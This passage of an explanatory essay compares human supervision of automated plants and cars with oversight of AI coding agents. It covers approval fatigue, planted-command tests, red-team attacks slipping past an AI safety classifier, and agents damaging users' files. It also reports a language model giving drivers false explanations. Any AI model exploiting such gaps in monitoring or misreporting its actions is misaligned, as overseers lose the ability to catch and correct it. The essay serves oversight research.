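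| One in 1,000 hours | 85% | One in about 6,700 hours |

Making the automation ten times more reliable makes the car ten times safer if drivers stay equally alert, but more dangerous than before if the improvement leads them to catch only 85 per cent of its errors. Nobody knows exactly how drivers' alertness changes as automation improves. In the 1993 gauge experiment, people supervised good and poor automation about equally badly, which would suggest that safety improves steadily with reliability. However, studies of cars have found that drivers look away more with newer systems, which would count against steady improvement.

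Keeping a human supervisor makes sense only if the person can recognise errors, has enough time to act, and has the information and skill to choose the right action. Board operators often meet these conditions. Plants run into situations no programmer foresaw, and the Toledo operators dealt with one successfully in 2019. A driver at 75 mph often has too little time, unless the system keeps them driving and intervenes only in an emergency.

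A machine without a supervisor has to be safe enough alone, recognise when it has reached its limits, and bring itself to a safe state. The car in the first row would be safer without a driver only if its automation made fewer than one dangerous error in 10,000 hours, a hundredfold improvement. Somebody must also take over the driver's unofficial duties, such as noticing an odd noise.

The second policy is hard to carry out because companies usually test whether a car can do without a supervisor by having a person supervise it, which is the job the policy is meant to abolish. The Tempe crash happened during such a test. Companies can limit the danger by using trained drivers, keeping shifts short, putting two people in the car and checking the recordings.

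### Shutting down a plant and stopping a car

The choice also depends on what happens when the automation can no longer control the process. Many plants can reach a safe state without human skill. A safety instrumented function can stop the feed, cut the heat and leave the material in its vessels while people work out what went wrong. Such a plant can combine the two policies, as Bainbridge recommended, so that operators handle slow problems and an automatic shutdown handles fast ones.

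Shutdown can be complicated. Immediately after it stops, a nuclear reactor still produces 6 or 7 per cent of the heat it produces at full power, and such leftover heat damaged the core at Three Mile Island. Some chemical reactions continue to heat up after the feed stops. Restarting is also hazardous, as Texas City showed. These are reasons to design the shutdown carefully and decide in advance when to use it.

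A car has fewer safe options at high speed. At 25 mph it can brake to a halt in about 9 metres, and a stationary taxi on a city street is mostly a nuisance. Braking to a halt from 75 mph on a motorway leaves the car in a live lane, where the next driver may not see it in time, as in both fatal Ford crashes. Reaching the hard shoulder is safer, but slowing gently to a stop, at 2 metres per second squared, takes about 17 seconds and 280 metres. The car must steer, brake and monitor the surrounding traffic throughout, even though one of those functions may have failed.

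A Level 4 car on a motorway needs back-up steering, braking, sensing and power that work long enough to get it off the road.

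## What the accidents suggest for people working with AI

None of the 30 process accidents in the 2025 comparison involved AI. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this but still treat the accidents as a guide to what will go wrong when plants adopt AI. The inference is sound for the parts of an operator's job that AI would leave unchanged, but predictions about the other parts need separate evidence.

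An operator working with AI would still supervise a machine that is right nearly all the time, and most checks would still find nothing. Because checking takes time, operators would probably do less of it as the machine improved.

AI also differs from a conventional controller in ways that make it harder to supervise. An engineer can read the rule in the example tank's controller and work out how far the valve will open at any level. Nobody can do this for a system that has learned its behaviour from data, so good results in familiar conditions are a poor guide to how it will behave in unfamiliar ones. A software update can change the system's behaviour overnight, leaving the operator with experience of a version that is no longer running. A language model can answer an operator's questions, but it can also give a convincing reason for a wrong answer, whereas a stuck gauge only shows a wrong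 reading.

The difference between AI and older automation is easy to blur. The Buncefield fire involved a stuck gauge and a disabled switch, and no AI, but *Assessment of Situation Awareness Conflict Risk between Human and AI* (Wen, Amin and colleagues, 2023) gives it as an example of too much dependence on AI-based technology.

### The study's recommendations

Besides clearer alarms, Wen and colleagues recommend diagnostic software that combines data from several kinds of sensor to predict trouble, and physical interlocks to reduce plants' reliance on procedures. The accidents give the strongest support to the interlocks. The pin that now holds the Buncefield switch's lever in place and the stop on the Toledo gas plant valve both work when nobody is paying attention, and neither requires AI.

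The case for predictive diagnostics is weaker. At Texas City and Buncefield, comparing the flow into the tank or tower with its level would have revealed the problem, and this takes only arithmetic. Prediction would also produce false alarms, which can far outnumber the true ones when real faults are rare, as in the earlier gas detector example.

For cars, the study also recommends fixed rules to fall back on when learned software may fail. These resemble a plant's safety instrumented functions, but a plant can usually close a valve safely, whereas a car that brakes hard for a bridge at 75 mph may cause a crash. Ford's 65 mph limit was a fixed rule that avoided this danger, but it also made the system ignore stationary cars. Automatic emergency braking is a better model because it has a good safety record.

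Wen and colleagues describe automated driving as the more mature field and say plants should learn from it. This may be true of sensing, but plants have much longer experience with independent safeguards, which a Level 2 car largely lacks. Wen and colleagues also call for simulations and trials with people.

The accidents also support four more specific expectations. People who only monitor a system will miss failures. Someone who is supposed to intervene needs time, authority and information. A system has to show its actual state and limits. Safeguards have to be maintained, and so does people's ability to monitor them. Experiments with AI now provide some evidence on each expectation.

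### An AI adviser in the control room

In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 people dealt with upsets in a simulated formaldehyde plant. About half used an AI support system (the stated group sizes, 23 and 25, add up to 48). The system detected faults using a diagram of causes and probabilities built from expert knowledge. A controller trained by trial and error then suggested a value for the operator to enter.

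People with the adviser acted and finished sooner, followed the written procedure more closely and reported less workload. They returned the plant to a safe state about as often as people without it, but scored lower on a combined measure of how well they had stabilised the plant. They also scored lower on situation awareness, although the paper's abstract reports an increase. During an alarm flood, participants had trouble following the suggestions precisely and recovering the plant.

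Abbas and colleagues treated the adviser's suggestions as optimal, so the experiment tested only how people perform when the adviser is right. In a real plant, a fouled sensor would eventually lead it to make a wrong suggestion, and operators who are less aware of the process seem less likely to notice. Researchers studying conventional automation dispute the same trade-off between routine performance and the handling of failures.

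A good study also has to separate the AI adviser's effect from the effects of other improvements. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four equal groups. The first group had a basic control room, the second also had rationalised alarms, the third added on-screen procedures, and the fourth added the AI adviser. Someone comparing only the first and last groups could attribute the benefits of the rationalised alarms to the AI.

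Amazu and colleagues also searched the simulator's logs for behaviour that predicts whether someone will respond correctly to an alarm, such as how quickly they react and how many screens they open, and found some useful predictors. A plant could collect such data without the cameras that cars need, because operators do most of their work through the control system.

### When the operator and the AI disagree

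An operator and an AI can look at the same tank and reach different conclusions. Wen, Amin and colleagues call this an interpretation conflict, and try to measure it. Each party assigns a probability to every possible state of the plant, and the method calculates how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, using a measure called cross-entropy. In its usual form, this is

−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

where p is one party's probability for each state and q is the other's. Suppose the AI puts the chance that the tank is normal at 90 per cent and the chance that it is overfilling at 10 per cent, while the operator puts them at 20 and 80. The cross-entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.8), or about 1.47. If the operator agreed exactly with the AI, it would be about 0.33. It is still above zero because both are unsure, so the measure mixes doubt with disagreement.

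The method then converts the distance into a probability of conflict and a severity, multiplies the two, and treats a result of 0.5 or more as alarming. Wen, Amin and colleagues tried it on a simulated tank that separates oil from gas, using one controller to represent the AI and a simpler one to represent the operator. No people took part, so the results show how the calculation behaves but not how human operators would.

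A warning that the person and the AI disagree could still be useful, since it would prompt someone to check a second instrument. But it would not catch an error they share. At Texas City, the board operator believed a screen that wrongly showed a falling level, and an AI using the same instrument might have reached the same conclusion.

### Approving what an agent does

Most of the recent evidence on supervising AI at work comes from programmers. Many of them use agents, AI systems that complete tasks by editing files, running commands and taking other steps on their own. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users to approve each risky step. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests.

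That figure alone does not prove carelessness. If 99 per cent of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of them. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research firm run a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. Anthropic also ran the same commands past an automatic check, a separate AI classifier. The published totals imply this breakdown:

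| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the automatic check caught 89 per cent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, a decline like the one Mackworth measured in his clock test.

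The testers' probability of failure on demand, a measure engineers use for safety functions, was 0.86, and the automatic check's was 0.11. Neither meets safety integrity level 1, which requires 0.1 or less. Adding a person to the automatic check would have caught six more of the 1,053 commands and lowered the probability to 0.104, which is still slightly too high.

Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when people let it run longer, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also had no stake in the code, and a developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But real users do stop reviewing, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the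 agent to proceed without asking.

### Busy but not checking

People can also miss errors while working hard to find them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

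In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would asking the agent to check its work. A programmer who entered a charge and an equal refund would expect a balance of zero and see at once that something was wrong. For all 71 defects, the programmers got this far:

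| What the programmer did | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the remaining two defects in other ways. The biggest loss came between the first two rows, where people ran checks without a particular error in mind. The lesson about monitors therefore has to change, because giving people something to do is not enough unless it leads them to predict a result and compare it with what they see, as the nuclear operators did with their notes and graphs.

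One way to achieve this is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* uses the example of RisCanvi, a program in Catalonia that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials agree with it 96.8 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of its positive predictions are correct. In two experiments based on this kind of process, wrong advice reduced people's accuracy more when they saw it before judging for themselves than when they saw it afterwards. However, a person who works out every answer first saves little time by using the AI.

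### How supervision changes with experience

People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

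Anthropic takes the increase in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. This is plausible, but users who have switched approvals off can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so some of the increase may be objections they would previously have made by refusing approval. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing information or a correction, and in 17 per cent they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data do not show what share of dangerous actions users caught. People who disliked the agent had also probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

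In the defect experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with agents and success in fixing the silent defects, but success rose with programming skill. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This fits Bainbridge's argument that supervisors need the skills of the job they supervise. Several people in a preliminary interview study worried about losing those skills, and one said theirs were getting rusty because AI wrote all their code.

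A single success may also undo much of the alertness that follows a failure. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had ended in an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task since the failure. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

### Time to answer

People asked to approve a system's action may have the authority to refuse but too little time to use it. Vasquez, Negroni and colleagues (2026), in *ELI*, tested a car that talks to its driver. In a simulator, 28 people drove one route with a conventional system that asked them to take over and another with a language model that explained and discussed the car's plans. When the car proposed a manoeuvre, the driver had three to five seconds to accept or refuse. If the driver said nothing, the car's own software decided.

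Drivers let 70.9 per cent of lane-change proposals and 58.1 per cent of merge proposals time out. When they answered a lane-change proposal, the median response time was 0.28 seconds, about as long as it takes to react to a light. Many of these drivers had probably already decided or agreed by reflex. A driver who stayed silent might have checked the mirror and been satisfied, or might not have been listening.

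Vasquez and colleagues conclude that conversation turned drivers into active teammates without causing over-reliance. The car left its lane less often with the conversational system, and only a quarter as often on the urban route. But drivers using the conventional system took manual control more often, so some of the difference may come from their own steering. All four collisions with the conversational system happened after the driver had taken over. Drivers' skin conductance was also higher with that system, which could mean engagement or stress. One participant said they would trust it even when sleepy.

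People seem to use their authority more when an agent consults them before it starts. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to take single steps. The comparison is imperfect because people reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety, but a plan covers the whole task and the user can read it at leisure. Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and found that the developers set limits in advance and planned jointly with the agent, as well as watching it work and reviewing the result. Plant operators could similarly agree on a start-up plan with an AI adviser before the shift begins.

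### Showing what the system is doing

Approval requests from agents have the same flaw as the lamp at Three Mile Island, because they usually show a command instead of its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. Uninformative requests played a part in 31 of the reports. A better request would list the files that the command would change or delete.

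Research on transparency, meaning displays that show what an automatic system is doing and why, partly supports this idea. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments. When people had to accept or reject a machine's proposals, more transparency generally helped them accept good ones and reject bad ones, and it seldom increased their workload. The evidence of a benefit was weaker when people only watched, which suggests that information is most useful to people who have to make a decision.

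The results with licensed nuclear operators were mixed. When displays showed the automatic activity next to each piece of equipment, operators responded faster to upsets and noticed more deviations. In another experiment, one automatic system started up the whole plant, and operators who had separate displays describing its activities noticed fewer deviations and performed no better overall. They may have watched the displays instead of the plant. Only four of the 17 experiments used people experienced in the job, so van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution in applying the rest to real workplaces.

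More information also takes more time to read. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often skipped the reasoning an agent displayed because there was too much of it. In three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people's standards for a correct result were subjective and changed over time. This makes it harder to check the agent's work from a record of its steps.

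Explanations from a language model can also be false. In the driving simulator, 17 of the 214 spoken explanations contradicted what the car's software reported or added something to it. (The paper gives this as 8.7 per cent, but 17 out of 214 is 7.9 per cent.) Sometimes the software reported only that a lane change was unavailable, but the language model's explanation was that a nearby vehicle was in the way. A driver who looked and saw no vehicle would lose confidence in the system, while one who did not look would have a false picture of the road. A fixed message such as "lane change unavailable" would be less helpful but would always match what the software reported.

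Agents can also have hidden modes. Claude Code users can write a rule that lets the agent run any Python command without asking. Auto mode, in which the automatic check replaces most permission requests, ignores such broad rules. They take effect again when the user switches to another mode, but the settings file doesn't change. A user who has forgotten the rule might then expect a request that never comes. Ford's hands-free mode had a similar fault, because the icon stayed the same when the braking changed.

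### Testing the safeguards

An automatic check on an AI needs testing for the same reason as a high-level switch in a tank, because it can stop working without any visible sign. An attempt to improve the check can also make it worse in some cases. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Anthropic's automatic check with simulated dangerous actions and reported the ones that got through. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tried a new set of attacks. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

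Both versions need many test cases, because a small test can easily miss even a large change. A company would need to run about 300 attacks on each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that an update had doubled the miss rate from 7 to 14 per cent. Plants test their trips about once a year, but an AI that changes every few weeks would need testing with each change.

Human monitors also need testing. A company could follow the example of Anthropic's planted commands by occasionally inserting a harmless fake and telling people afterwards whether they caught it. In the defect experiment, programmers fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects before seeing their results at the halfway point and 51 per cent afterwards. They did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks.

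Without such practice, a human back-up may be of little use. If the automatic check blocks three of the agent's actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each step. The user may have reviewed nothing for hours, and must start reviewing just when the agent keeps trying actions that the check flags as dangerous. Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants.

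### Are two better than one?

Companies often keep a person in the process because they assume that a person and an AI together will do better than either alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this in 2024 by combining the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect.

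People and an AI together did better than the people alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the combination 69 per cent, so people must have changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. To gain from the AI, people have to know when to overrule it, which is easier for those who are good at the task.

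The combination also did worse on decisions than on creating things such as text, though few of the experiments covered creative work. Most of the AI systems tested are now old. As AI improves, it will more often outperform the person, and this evidence suggests that a human reviewer will then more often reduce accuracy. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) similarly cites a review of healthcare in which AI often improved clinicians' performance, but strong complementarity between the two was rare.

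These averages are not enough to decide whether to keep a person in a particular job. A reviewer who can only block actions, as in the planted-command test, can't let through anything the automatic check has stopped, but does add delay and needless refusals. The person may also be there to take responsibility or to handle cases the AI was not built for, and experiments seldom measure either.

### Is it a team?

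Many researchers describe a person and an AI working together as a team. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (Berretta, Tausch and colleagues, 2023) argues that this idea puts people's needs at the centre of the design. Workers may accept an AI more readily when they see it as a teammate, and they may keep the creative parts of the job while handing over the dull or dangerous ones. The word "team" also draws attention to what makes human teams work, such as communication and a shared understanding of the task.

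Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, has long argued against the metaphor of AI as a teammate. He prefers to think of AI as a powerful tool that people control, because people remain responsible for the result and a machine cannot share the blame. The accidents give another reason to doubt the metaphor. Members of a team rely on one another, and each may take less care as a result, as Uber and its driver did at Tempe. Berretta and colleagues' definition of a human team also includes a sense of "us" among its members. A person may feel this towards a machine, but the feeling is not evidence that the machine is reliable.

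The case for calling AI a teammate is strongest on coordination. Kargarnovin and colleagues reviewed 104 experiments and other studies, and concluded that people and AI work best together when users can predict what the AI will do and adjust how much they delegate during the task. They did not assess the quality of the individual studies, many of which used games. Berretta and colleagues quote four conditions from the US National Academies. People must be able to anticipate the AI's behaviour, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output and control it. These are good conditions, but they would apply equally well to a tool such as a crane. Researchers could test the metaphor directly by giving people the same AI, calling it a teammate for some and a tool for others, and counting how many of its errors each group caught.

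### The European oversight rule

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically, which the article calls automation bias.

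Awareness alone is a weak remedy, since explaining the bias to the students in Skitka's experiments did not reduce their omission errors. Article 26 of the Act is more practical. It requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list omits time, although a reviewer with hundreds of requests to approve in a day may have enough authority but only seconds for each. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

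These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and the supply of gas, water and electricity, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other safety laws. The list does not specifically mention chemical plants or coding agents. Cars come under separate vehicle rules, and Article 14 does not apply to them directly.
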